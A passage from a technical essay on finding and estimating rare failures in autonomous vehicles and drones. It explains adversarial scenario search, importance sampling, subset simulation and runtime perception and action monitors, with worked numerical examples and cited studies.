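The resulting scenario takes place on a straight, dry road in daylight. Its four parameters are the speeds of the two cars, the distance between them and how hard the front car brakes. Dividing each parameter's range into small steps gave 60,480 versions. The driving software Baidu Apollo controlled the rear car in a simulator, and Zhou scored each run by the shortest time to collision.

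In each round, the search changes one parameter by a random amount, moves to a nearby version that it hasn't tested, and simulates it. If the new version is more dangerous than the last, the search continues from there. If it is less dangerous, the search still continues from it with probability

P = exp(−Δ / T),

where Δ is the increase in the shortest time to collision and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. For an increase of half a second, the probability is 61% at a temperature of 1 and less than 1% at 0.1. By accepting worse results early on, the search avoids getting stuck near the first crash it finds.

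Of the 11,000 tests in Zhou's search, 23% ended in a crash, compared with 13.5% for a genetic algorithm and 4.4% for random choice. Zhou reports that the search found 97% of the known crash versions, but "known" here means found by at least one of the four methods compared. An independent estimate, based on the 4.4% crash rate in the random tests, puts the total at about 2,640 crashes in the whole set. Zhou's search found roughly 2,530, so the 97% figure is plausible.

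These results show that the search is efficient in a small space. Running all 60,480 versions would have taken only five or six times as many tests, so the main benefit would come with more parameters, which Zhou did not try. Each test also begins with the car already in position, and Apollo might never have driven itself into the position used in the hardest case. There, the car starts 13.5 metres behind another that is 11 metres per second slower, and must brake at about 6 metres per second squared to avoid hitting it.

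Zhou removed outlying speeds, distances and decelerations before the search began, and chose a common type of road, weather and light. Only two of the 143 crashes happened on ice, for example. These choices make sense for testing typical crashes, but they leave out much of the tail where rare failures lie.

### Steering generated traffic towards a crash

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model of vehicle movements in traffic and steered it towards generating collisions with the car being tested.

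The program first simulates the scene without interference and calculates which vehicles repeatedly come close to colliding with one another. A small language model then reads a description of the scene and removes unsuitable candidates, such as parked cars and vehicles whose routes don't conflict with the tested car's. For the few that remain, the program sketches a chain of events, such as a distant vehicle forcing a nearer one into the tested car's path. It mixes this sketch into the partly generated traffic and, at each remaining generation step, pushes the chosen vehicles towards the collision.

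In simplified form, the program tries to minimise

cost = failure term + λ × Σ over steps of ½ (push / noise level)².

The failure term decreases as the run gets closer to a collision. The second term grows with the size of the pushes. Guo and colleagues show that it equals a standard measure of how far the generated traffic departs from the model's ordinary traffic. A larger λ gives more realistic but less dangerous scenes. The program also pushes all vehicles to stay on the road and obey physical limits.

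The researchers compared their method with several earlier generators, including STRIVE and CTG, on scenes from nuScenes. The realism score measures how closely quantities such as speed and acceleration match those in real traffic, and higher is better.

| Generator | Runs with a collision | Realism score | Runs in which a vehicle left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 1.2% | 0.80 | 0.20% |
| STRIVE | 51.3% | 0.61 | 3.31% |
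| Guo and colleagues | 60.3% | 0.74 | 0.14% |

Without retraining, the method caused collisions in 78.6% of runs on nuPlan, another collection of recordings, compared with 57.1% for the only other method tested there.

The choice of vehicles strongly affected the collision rate. When the program picked them at random, 28.6% of runs ended in a collision. Picking vehicles that often came close to others raised this only to 31.4%, but adding the language model's filter raised it to 53.6%. In a separate test, the researchers removed the parts of the method that encouraged realistic driving. The collision rate rose to 87.9%, but vehicles left the road more often and the average impact speed was much higher.

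They also compared three fairly simple controllers. One, called BITS, collided in 25.7% of runs, half as often as the other two, but at an average of nearly 20 metres per second, compared with about 2 for the others. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, a typical BITS collision released roughly 80 times as much energy. Developers who compared only collision rates would therefore have chosen the controller with the most severe collisions.

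Guo and colleagues then trained one of the controllers on the generated scenes. Its collision rate fell by 30% to 37.5% in scenes not used in training. The program can generate new scenes against each improved version of the controller, which partly answers the objection that a fixed test suite stops finding bugs.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search program will use anything that lowers the safety margin, including mistakes in the simulator. Suppose a simulator produces a false crash in 10 of 100,000 random runs. These would hardly affect an average over all the runs, but a search for crashes could return them first. Simulator artefacts may therefore make up a much larger share of the failures it lists than of ordinary simulated runs.

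Aviation has the best evidence on how simulation compares with reality. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the traffic models used to develop ACAS X came from nine months of radar recordings covering much of the continental United States. The developers still flew 279 scripted encounters in two series of tests. The flights revealed several performance problems and gave the team data to correct and validate its simulators. A later nine-month trial in normal operation led to further changes to the alerts and to the software that tracks other aircraft.

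*RoboDx* (2026) cites studies of drones and robots in which researchers could use simulation to reproduce most bugs in the drone software ArduPilot and in navigation software, although developers say simulation is hard to use for testing. These studies measure how many real bugs can be reproduced in a simulator, but testers also need to know how many failures found in a simulator would happen in reality.

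MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, tries to narrow the gap between simulation and reality by starting from real operation. The program first adjusts a simulated scene until the drone behaves as it did in a recorded flight, then changes the scene to make it harder. ANYbotics tried the approach on its four-legged robots for six months and found deficiencies in their algorithms that manual testing had missed. The company now requires the tests before each release.

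The evidence for cars is weaker. Koren et al., Zhou et al. and Guo et al. worked entirely in simulation, so their results don't show what share of the failures would happen to a real car.

Engineers can still learn from a simulated failure without trusting every detail. The car at Koren's crosswalk, for example, ignored people beside the road, and anyone can confirm this by reading its rules. A simulator can also help engineers compare two versions of the same software, since many of the simulator's errors will affect both. But when a failure depends on exact tyre grip or on how a lidar beam reflects from wet clothing, engineers need to reproduce it on a test track before they redesign the car.

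### Can a search find a black swan?

These methods can find failures that nobody anticipated, if the simulator includes all the factors that combine to cause them. The designers of ACAS X knew that pilots respond late and that aircraft cross in altitude, but the search found a particular combination of these that defeats the system. Such a failure could count as a black swan if it happened in service.

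A search can find only failures that its simulator and scenario parameters can represent. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, pilots always complied with an instruction after their response delay. But in 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one obeyed an air traffic controller instead of their collision avoidance system. No choice of disturbances in that simulator could have produced this accident, although it was already well known. Similarly, Zhou's four parameters can't describe a flooded underpass.

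Adaptive stress testing has a further limitation when people wrongly believe that an event is impossible, as in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*. If the disturbance model gives the event a probability of zero, its log-probability is minus infinity, and no bonus for causing a failure can offset that. Even if the probability is small but positive, the adversary will turn to more likely failures first. This is sensible for reducing ordinary risk, but because the reward treats all failures alike, the adversary will favor a likely scrape over an unlikely disaster. Testers can correct this by counting only severe outcomes as failures.

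Generators trained on recordings have much the same problem. The penalty that keeps Guo's traffic realistic also discourages anything missing from the recordings. Testers can relax the penalty, but they then get more impossible scenes and have no data to distinguish them from possible scenes that haven't happened yet.

Searches also miss failures that the oracle doesn't detect. In Lee and colleagues' method, a run ends as soon as the failure occurs, so a search for collisions could not have found the dragging in the Cruise crash. Testers would have to define the failure as moving off with a person under the car and start the search after the impact.

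Koopman and Wagner recommend robustness testing for black swans, and it avoids some of these limits. Testers can't list every reason why a lidar might stop sending data, but they can cut off the data and see what the car does. That one test covers a loose cable, a bird's nest on the sensor and causes that nobody has imagined. Robustness testing works for surprises that reach the controller as missing, late or corrupted data. It can't help when the data are valid but the car misinterprets them, as with a construction worker holding a stop sign.

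### What a carmaker's engineers thought

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, presented 17 research papers on testing to 21 practitioners at a long-established carmaker. The company's engineers had first proposed 12 questions about testing, and five of the engineers had rated them for importance and urgency. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5 each, were how to test "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving actions, and how to argue that this testing is complete. Sixteen of the papers addressed the first question, all by generating dangerous scenarios, and only one addressed the second.

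The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant, and the company already used some similar ones. They particularly liked a method that calculates the hardest situations a car can still handle, because differences between systems are clearest in those situations. They also saw a use for searches that compare two versions of the same software.

They mainly doubted realism, and questioned a method that alters camera images pixel by pixel because a real camera might never record such images. They were much more interested in a simulated T-shirt with a pattern that confuses the driving system. They had already seen a system partly or completely miss people because of the colour of their clothing, much as Koopman's team had with bright yellow.

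The practitioners also worried about the number of parameters. Even simple scenarios have many, and they could not tell from the papers which ones the researchers had varied or how well the methods would work with more.

Some methods did not fit the company's tools. Many of its scenarios are replays of recorded drives that engineers can't freely modify, so a search program would have little to vary. The practitioners found one generator promising. It uses a model that handles images and text to choose the most dangerous vehicle, a diffusion model to plan that vehicle's path, and another to produce video from several cameras. But they thought connecting so many parts to their existing systems would take a lot of engineering work. They also wanted a common framework for comparing methods, which the field lacks. Zhou and Guo, for instance, tested different driving software against different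 rivals and used different measures of danger.

The review covers only one company, and the practitioners' opinions may not be typical of the industry. The San Francisco blackout gives reason to question one of their priorities. They considered a method for finding deadlocks less important than methods for finding collisions, though they thought it might matter more with many vehicles. In a deadlock, several autonomous vehicles wait for one another indefinitely. Waymo's stranded cars were waiting mainly for remote workers, not for each other, but they also blocked streets without hitting anything, so a search that counts only collisions would have missed them.

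## Estimating how often rare failures occur

Developers need to know a system's failure probability to judge whether it is safe enough. This is the chance that it fails when situations come up as often as they do in ordinary operation. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) separates estimating this probability from finding a failure or finding the most likely one, which are the goals of the search methods above.

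A list of failures found by a search can't be used to estimate how often failures occur, because the search selected which scenarios to run. In Zhou's study, the crash rate was higher in the search than in the random tests, but neither rate applies to the road. The search was designed to favour dangerous versions of the scenario, and the random tests treated every combination of speed, distance and braking as equally common, although some combinations are more common than others in real traffic.

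### The cost of plain simulation

The obvious remedy is to draw scenarios from the nominal distribution, simulate them and count the failures. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo simulation. If the true failure probability is p and testers make n independent runs, the share of failures has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p) / (pn)) ≈ 1 / √(pn).

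In n runs with failure probability p, testers can expect to see pn failures. The precision of their estimate depends on how many failures they see rather than how many runs they make. For a relative error of 10%, they need about 100 failures, or about 100/p runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the equivalent rule that estimating a probability of 10^(−r) takes 10^(r+2) runs.

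If a car were exactly as safe as the average American driver in 2025, measuring its death rate this precisely would take about 9 billion simulated miles. The rule of three requires only 273 million because it sets an upper limit on the death rate instead of measuring it.

A small example helps compare methods. Suppose a single number x represents everything random in a drone test, such as the strength of a gust. It follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the drone crashes if x exceeds 4. The probability of a crash is about 0.0000317, or 1 in 32,000, so plain simulation needs about 3.2 million runs.

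### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing scenarios from a distribution in which failures are more common and correcting for the change. Suppose 1% of a taxi's trips take place in fog, but testers simulate fog in half of their 1,000 runs. Foggy runs are overrepresented, so each gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If the taxi crashes in 10 of the 500 foggy runs and never in clear weather, the weighted total is 0.2 crashes in 1,000 runs, or 0.0002 per trip. That equals the 1% chance of fog times the 2% chance of a crash in fog.

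In general, each run's weight is

w(x) = nominal density of x / sampling density of x,

and the estimate is the average of the weights, counting zero for every run that doesn't fail:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) over the runs that fail.

This works because the sampling density cancels out. A scenario that the testers draw 50 times too often counts one-fiftieth as much each time.

For the drone, the testers could sample from a bell curve centred on 4 instead of 0. About half the runs then end in a crash, and the weight is w(x) = e^(8 − 4x). A crash at x = 4.2 adds 0.00015 to the total, while one at x = 5 adds only 0.000006, because gusts that strong are much rarer in reality.

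The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary. The average squared result of a run is e^16 times the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 8, or about 5.5p². Subtracting the squared mean, p², leaves a variance of about 4.5p². For a relative error of 10%, the variance of the average must be 0.01p², so the testers need about 450 runs, roughly 7,000 times fewer than before.

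### When the sampling distribution misses a failure

Suppose the drone also crashes when x is below −3, perhaps because it handles gusts from the other side badly. The true failure probability is now about 0.00138. Testers who know only about the first kind of crash still sample around 4, where a value below −3 comes up about once in 780 billion runs. Their 450 runs will almost certainly give an estimate near 0.00003, which is about 44 times too low but has an apparent error of 10%.

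The testers can't detect this from the reported precision, because they calculate it from their runs, none of which contains the second kind of crash. The formula is still unbiased, so the estimates would average out to the right answer over enough repetitions. If a run below −3 did occur, its weight would be at least 485 million and the estimate would jump far above the truth, but nobody will ever make enough runs for this to happen.

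*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem "under-coverage" and notes that it can occur even when the new distribution produces many more failures than the old one. A high failure rate during testing therefore doesn't show that the estimate is good. In *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) writes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also give an infinite variance.

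A common safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the nominal distribution. If half of the drone's runs came from that distribution, about one run in 1,500 would produce a crash below −3, and 10,000 runs would almost certainly include one. No weight could exceed 2, so a single run could not badly distort the estimate.

### Learning where to sample

The ideal sampling distribution would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in reality. Every run would then have a weight of exactly p, the probability of failure, so one run would be enough to find p. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing p, but the cross-entropy method approximates it in rounds.

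The testers choose an adjustable family of distributions, such as bell curves with a movable centre. In each round, the program draws samples, keeps the most dangerous tenth, and moves the centre to their average, weighted to reflect their nominal frequencies. It stops once that tenth consists of failures. With enough samples per round, the drone example would go like this:

| Round | Centre of sampling | Most dangerous tenth starts at | New centre |
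|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60, so the program uses all failures above 4 | 4.23 |

Sampling around 4.23 is about as efficient as sampling around 4, and the program found this centre without prior information about where the failures were. The cross-entropy method is named after cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one distribution matches another. Each update picks the distribution in the family that best matches the dangerous samples.

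Like falsification, the method needs a numerical measure of danger, such as a safety margin. It also depends on the chosen family of distributions. A single bell curve can fit one failure region and miss another, with the result described above.

Estimates can also become less reliable in long scenarios, because a scenario's weight is the product of one ratio per step, so small changes compound. If the testers shift a normally distributed disturbance by half a standard deviation at each step, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.28 per step. After 100 steps it is about 70 billion, and a few runs with huge weights can dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) says that existing methods don't scale to such problems, and proposes sampling distributions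 that depend on the system's current state. For example, a simulated pedestrian could behave normally until the car is close, and only then become more likely to step out.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation avoids weights altogether. It splits a rare failure into a series of less rare steps, each more dangerous than the last, and multiplies their probabilities:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(failure given the last level).

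The program first makes 1,000 ordinary runs and sets level 1 so that the most dangerous 100 exceed it. It then makes small random changes to those 100 to produce more runs above level 1. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that preserves the nominal frequencies, and rejects any change that would take the run back below the level. This technique is called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The most dangerous tenth of the new set defines level 2, and so on. For the drone, the levels would be close to these:

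| Level | x exceeds | Probability given the previous level | Probability overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Failure | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0000317 |

With 1,000 runs per level, 100 of them carried over from the previous level, this takes about 4,600 runs. The relative error would be about 20% if the runs were independent, but it will be somewhat larger in practice because each new run resembles the one it came from. Plain simulation would need about 790,000 runs for an error of 20%.

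One of the methods that Song and colleagues showed to a carmaker's practitioners applies subset simulation to driving, using a scenario distribution learned from real traffic. The practitioners already used similar techniques in their own tests.

The method also assumes that danger increases gradually before a failure. A taxi whose distance reading turns into "not a number" may keep a perfect margin until it fails to brake. The levels would then lead the program towards ordinary near misses and away from the fault.

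### Testing with trained traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied importance sampling to whole stretches of traffic. They built a simulator in which the surrounding vehicles drive as people did in two large sets of recordings from Michigan. Based on the traffic, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle will make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, while the others keep driving normally. The program records how much it has changed each probability, so it can weight every crash correctly.

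The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward that is highest when the estimate varies least. In a related test, ordinary training made no progress because crashes are so rare. They therefore removed all moments when no other vehicle could affect the risk of a crash, which discarded 99.8% of the time steps on a two-lane highway. Liu and Feng's analysis of rarity uses the same idea, that ordinary examples add only noise.

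Feng and colleagues first trained the network on traffic that it had itself produced. The network learned to avoid crashes that were hard to evaluate, so the estimate looked less variable but was too low. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that gave a dangerous move a 1% chance, whatever the network had learned.

The main experiment used 400-metre drives by a simulated car. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence took 190 million drives in plain simulation and an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was about 940-fold.

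The researchers also checked the answer by running 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic. The car crashed in about 1 in 6 million of these, compared with 1 in 310 in the trained traffic. Simply counting crashes in the trained traffic would therefore have overestimated the rate 20,000-fold. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. The check is fairly coarse, because the 234 million ordinary drives produced only about 37 crashes.

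Feng and colleagues then put a real car, running the open-source software Autoware, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 laps of one track and 117 tests on the other, and calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. Their largest claimed speed-up, about 100,000-fold, comes from this comparison. The track result is weaker evidence than the simulated one because the researchers could not drive 20 million laps to check it, and they used a simpler traffic model to make the track tests practical. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests could not reveal failures of its cameras or lidar.

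The study mainly varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, two of the six kinds of condition that make up a driving scenario. It left out weather and temporary changes such as construction sites.

### A commercial truck

Most such methods have been demonstrated on simple driving software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two of them on software from Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. In the simulated scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

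In 2,000 runs with ordinary random errors, the truck never crashed. A simple driver model that researchers often use as a stand-in crashed in 40% of its random runs, so results from such models may not apply to commercial software. Adaptive stress testing, the search for likely failures described earlier, caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other method, diffusion-based failure sampling, repeatedly trains a generator on the most dangerous 30% of its own samples, much as the cross-entropy method does. It caused collisions in only about 3% of 300 runs, but these collisions were more varied, and the errors behind them were far more plausible.

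Neither percentage measures how often the truck would crash. Warner and colleagues did not weight the collisions or estimate a failure probability, despite the words "importance sampling" in the title. By the rule of three, the 2,000 random runs put the failure probability below about 0.15% in this scenario, under the assumed sensor errors. This is the only limit that follows from their data. The study shows that the search methods can find failures in commercial software, which is a necessary first step towards an estimate.

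### A guarantee for a limited number of runs

An importance-sampling estimate is right on average, but developers run only one series of tests and need to know how wrong its estimate could be. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that holds with a chosen confidence for any number of runs.

They first train a statistical model to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. They then draw a share α of the runs from the region it identifies and the rest from the nominal distribution, so that no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). If the N weighted results have mean m and variance V, then with probability at least 1 − β,

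failure probability ≤ m + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)).

The second term shrinks when the sampling distribution fits the failures well. The third term is needed for the guarantee to hold without assuming a good fit.

In one test, a simulated drone had to stay within a range of heights for five seconds. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the new limit was 0.0138. The standard limit from a million plain runs was 0.0143. A reference simulation with 100 million runs put the true value at about 0.0137, so the new limit was much tighter, but either would have been good enough for most purposes.

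Failures with a probability above 1% aren't very rare, and the advantage disappears when failures are much rarer. Suppose the true probability is one in a million and developers want to show with 95% confidence that it is below two in a million. The third term alone requires at least 8.6 million runs, however good the sampling distribution is, while plain simulation would typically need about 6 million. The third term requires so many because only the nominal runs can rule out a failure region that nobody targeted, and this takes at least as many nominal runs as the rule of three requires. The savings of a thousandfold or more in other studies depend on the assumption that the sampling distribution covers every important kind of failure.

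### When the nominal distribution is wrong

All these methods estimate the failure probability under the nominal distribution that the testers supply. More runs reduce sampling error but do not correct errors in that distribution.

Suppose the gusts that hit the drone have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. The chance that x exceeds 4 is then about 0.000138, more than four times the original figure. This 10% mistake about the wind affects the answer much more than the 10% sampling error from the testers' 450 runs. Estimates of rare events are especially sensitive to such mistakes because they depend on the far end of the distribution, where the testers have the least data. If extreme values follow a power law, as Chen and colleagues found for variation in driving, a bell curve fitted to ordinary days could be wrong by far more.

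Feng and colleagues compared their estimate with one from 234 million ordinary drives. Both sets of drives used the same model of human driving, so the comparison could detect only sampling error. If real drivers cut in more often than the model predicts, both estimates would be equally wrong.

In the truck study, Warner and colleagues assume sensor errors as large as a specification would allow, rather than measuring real ones. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This may not hold if real errors persist. Their model draws a new error at each moment, so ten errors in a row to the left have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. A badly aligned sensor could err to the left all day while staying well within the specification. This matters because the collisions found by adaptive stress testing required the errors to lean to the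 left.

Testers can at least check how much their estimate depends on the assumed nominal distribution by recalculating the weights of the same simulated runs for several plausible distributions. If the estimate changes fourfold, as in the drone example, they would do better to spend money on measuring the wind than on more simulation. DNV helped to develop the 2026 guarantee, and its *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* similarly says that the result depends on a realistic simulator and an appropriate nominal distribution. It recommends stating these assumptions openly so that others can challenge them.

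### Events with a probability of zero

Reweighting can't correct for an event that the nominal distribution rules out. The nominal density is the numerator of the weight, so when it is zero, the weight is zero. If the testers' model assigns zero probability to a flooded underpass, even a thousand simulated crashes there would add nothing to the estimate.

Feng and colleagues' highway simulations contain a more ordinary example. The surrounding vehicles could brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, while Dietrich and colleagues give 8 as typical of hard braking. A full emergency stop by the car in front therefore had a probability of zero, so the estimated crash rate excludes crashes caused by one. Feng and colleagues say their method would also work with more realistic manoeuvres, but these would have to be added to the simulation.

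Even a small gap in a simulation's model can matter when the estimated failure rate is very low. Suppose a simulation gives a taxi a fatal crash rate of 1 in 100 million trips. If one trip in a million involves something outside the model, and 1% of those trips end in a fatal crash, the true rate is twice the estimate. Simulation can't provide either figure, but a Good-Turing estimate from the fleet's log of surprises could help with how often trips involve something outside the model.

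### What could replace test miles

Road tests remain necessary because real driving includes events that nobody modelled, but developers would like to do fewer of them. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance driven in tests and concluded that none can fully replace road tests. The car supplier Continental funded the work, but it would benefit from shorter tests, so its interests don't explain this conclusion.

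Betschinske and colleagues start from an example in ISO 21448 that applies the reasoning behind the rule of three to false braking by automatic emergency braking systems. The example uses 67% confidence instead of 95%, so a system must drive little more than a third as far without braking falsely. Raising the confidence from 67% to 99% would multiply that distance by about 4.2. The researchers regard lowering the confidence as the easiest way to shorten a test, but a poor one because the uncertainty remains.

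A better way is to base the acceptable rate of false braking on the collisions it causes, since most false braking is harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that one false braking in 50 causes a rear-end collision and that society accepts one such collision per 10 million kilometres. The system may then brake falsely once per 200,000 kilometres, and the test can be 50 times shorter.

Developers can also split the failure into steps. An emergency braking system brakes falsely only after its software wrongly predicts a collision, and these wrong predictions are much more common than false braking. Developers can measure how often they occur and what share of them lead to braking, then multiply the two. This applies the principle of subset simulation to road data. If each measurement has 97.5% confidence, the product has at least 95% confidence. Wrong predictions that lead to braking are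 still rare, so developers would like to use recordings from older vehicles, but they must then show that those recordings represent the new vehicle.

Importance sampling could in principle apply to road tests too. A company would send its cars along difficult routes and weight the results to represent ordinary driving. Betschinske and colleagues found no one who had done this. They doubt anyone could work out the weights reliably, because a route has so many relevant features, such as its curves and weather.

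They see more promise in extreme value analysis, which estimates the frequency of collisions from the closest near misses. Statisticians use the same approach to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. In earlier studies of ordinary driving, the estimates agreed with accident statistics and required much less driving than counting crashes would have. But the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness.

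Betschinske and colleagues prioritize research on these two methods of studying the events that lead up to a failure because developers also learn from them how the system behaves. Both methods work best for failures preceded by near misses or wrong predictions. A failure like the dragging in the Cruise crash may have no earlier near misses to extrapolate from.

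## Monitors that watch for danger during operation

A monitor can check situations that nobody foresaw, but its designers have to decide whether it observes the sensor data, the objects the software detects, the action the controller proposes or the meaning of the whole scene. The monitor will miss different failures depending on which of these it observes.

| Monitor | What it checks | When it raises an alarm | Typical response | What it misses |
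|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Sensor data | The data are unlike the training data | Discard the software's output and slow down | Errors on familiar data |
| Output | Detected objects and their labels | Confidence is low, or labels conflict | Treat the object as an unknown obstacle | Confident, consistent output that leads to an unsafe decision |
| Action | The proposed movement | The movement could cause a collision | Brake or block the action | Undetected objects, and harms outside its rule |
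| Context | The whole scene | An object doesn't have its usual meaning | Hand over to a fallback system | Sudden dangers and misread scenes |

### Input monitors

A neural network trained on dry, sunny streets may be unreliable in snow. Input monitors therefore flag data that differ from the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection.

One common detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an image is, given how the features of ordinary images vary together. Features are the numbers to which a network reduces an image before it decides what the image contains. For two features x and y, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of r,

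distance = √((x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)).

Suppose x is the brightness of a street scene and y is the sharpness of its shadows. Bright scenes usually have sharp shadows, so let r be 0.9. A very bright scene with very sharp shadows (x = 2, y = 2) has a distance of about 2.1. An equally bright scene with hardly any shadows (x = 2, y = −2), as in sunlit fog, has a distance of about 8.9. If the designers set the threshold at 2.45, which about 5% of ordinary scenes exceed, only the foggy scene triggers an alarm. Real networks have many more features, and most don't have such simple meanings.

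Even with this threshold, a monitor that checks two images a second would raise about six false alarms a minute on ordinary streets, too many for a taxi to make an emergency stop each time.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes the more basic objection that designers want to catch the network's errors, which overlap only partly with unfamiliar images. When the researchers brightened a set of test images, the network still classified about 80% of them correctly, so a monitor that rejected them all would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The network also misclassified about 6% of the unaltered images. A detector of unfamiliar data would miss these errors even if it worked as intended, because the images are familiar.

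The researchers then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using 27 sets of such images and two networks. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of objects the network had never learned, the detector usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the researchers blurred or brightened the images, or altered them to deceive the network.

The test images were small pictures of things like animals and house numbers, and the result depends on how many of them were unfamiliar to the network. On a real road, the detector could miss a much larger share of the errors. Suppose 1% of the images a taxi's network processes are unfamiliar, and the network is wrong about half of those and 1% of the rest. In 10,000 images, it makes 50 errors on unfamiliar images and 99 on familiar ones. Even a detector that perfectly identifies unfamiliar images would miss the 99 errors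 on familiar ones, about two-thirds of the total.

Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how many errors they catch. They also found that one monitor improved slightly when they excluded training images that the network had misclassified. But even a well-designed input monitor can't catch a false correct decision if the scene looks ordinary.

The right response depends on why the data are unfamiliar. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that a car can switch to a backup sensor if a camera fails. But if a dog crosses the road and the network has no category for dogs, the network can't give a correct answer, so the car must respond without waiting for one.

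### Output monitors

The simplest output monitor raises an alarm when the network's confidence in its answer falls below a threshold. This works only if confidence drops when the network is wrong, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that networks can be wrong with high confidence.

Other output monitors check whether the answers are consistent over time or between sensors. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, the car's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and labelled her "vehicle", then "other", then "vehicle" again. The label later alternated between the two and ended as "bicycle", with a brief period as "unknown". Because of these changes, the software never determined where she was going.

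A monitor could treat any object as an obstacle once its label has changed twice. In this case, it would have raised an alarm 4.2 seconds before the impact. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in less than 3 seconds. But this rule is easy to write with hindsight, and designers would need to know how often the labels of harmless objects change.

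An output monitor's rules do not help when the labels are steady and correct. Suppose an autonomous taxi follows a truck carrying traffic lights. The camera detects traffic lights in every image with high confidence, the lidar detects solid objects in the same place, and their positions change smoothly. If the controller stops on a motorway in response, the monitor would find no error, because the objects really are traffic lights.

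### Action monitors

An action monitor checks what could happen if the vehicle takes the proposed action. A common rule for cars is a minimum following distance.

Suppose the car in front of a taxi brakes as hard as it can. If it travels at speed u and brakes at c, it stops after u²/(2c). The taxi, travelling at speed v, covers vt during its reaction time t, and then v²/(2b) while braking at b. To avoid a collision, the taxi must stop within the original gap plus the other car's stopping distance:

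minimum gap = vt + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c).

If the taxi is at least as fast as the other car and brakes no harder, the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so it's enough to compare their final positions.

For example, both vehicles travel at 15 metres per second. The taxi reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, while the other car can brake at 8. The minimum gap is 7.5 + 22.5 − 14.1, or about 16 metres.

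Now suppose the controller proposes to continue at the same speed 14 metres behind the other car. It may have correctly predicted that the car will not brake, but the monitor doesn't use this prediction. The monitor measures the gap and the two speeds, finds that the gap is too short, and overrides the controller, braking until the gap is long enough again. If the monitor did nothing and the car in front braked hard, the taxi would hit it at about 4 metres per second.

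This monitor can catch a decision that looks correct but is unsafe without finding a mistake in the controller's reasoning. It also works if the controller has kept its distance only by luck so far. But its protection depends on the assumed values. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry, it stops much more abruptly than it could by braking, and a 16-metre gap may not be enough.

Aircraft designers use a similar arrangement. *Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues) describes how the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. In a more general version, called the Simplex architecture, a simple controller takes over before the system reaches a state from which it cannot recover.

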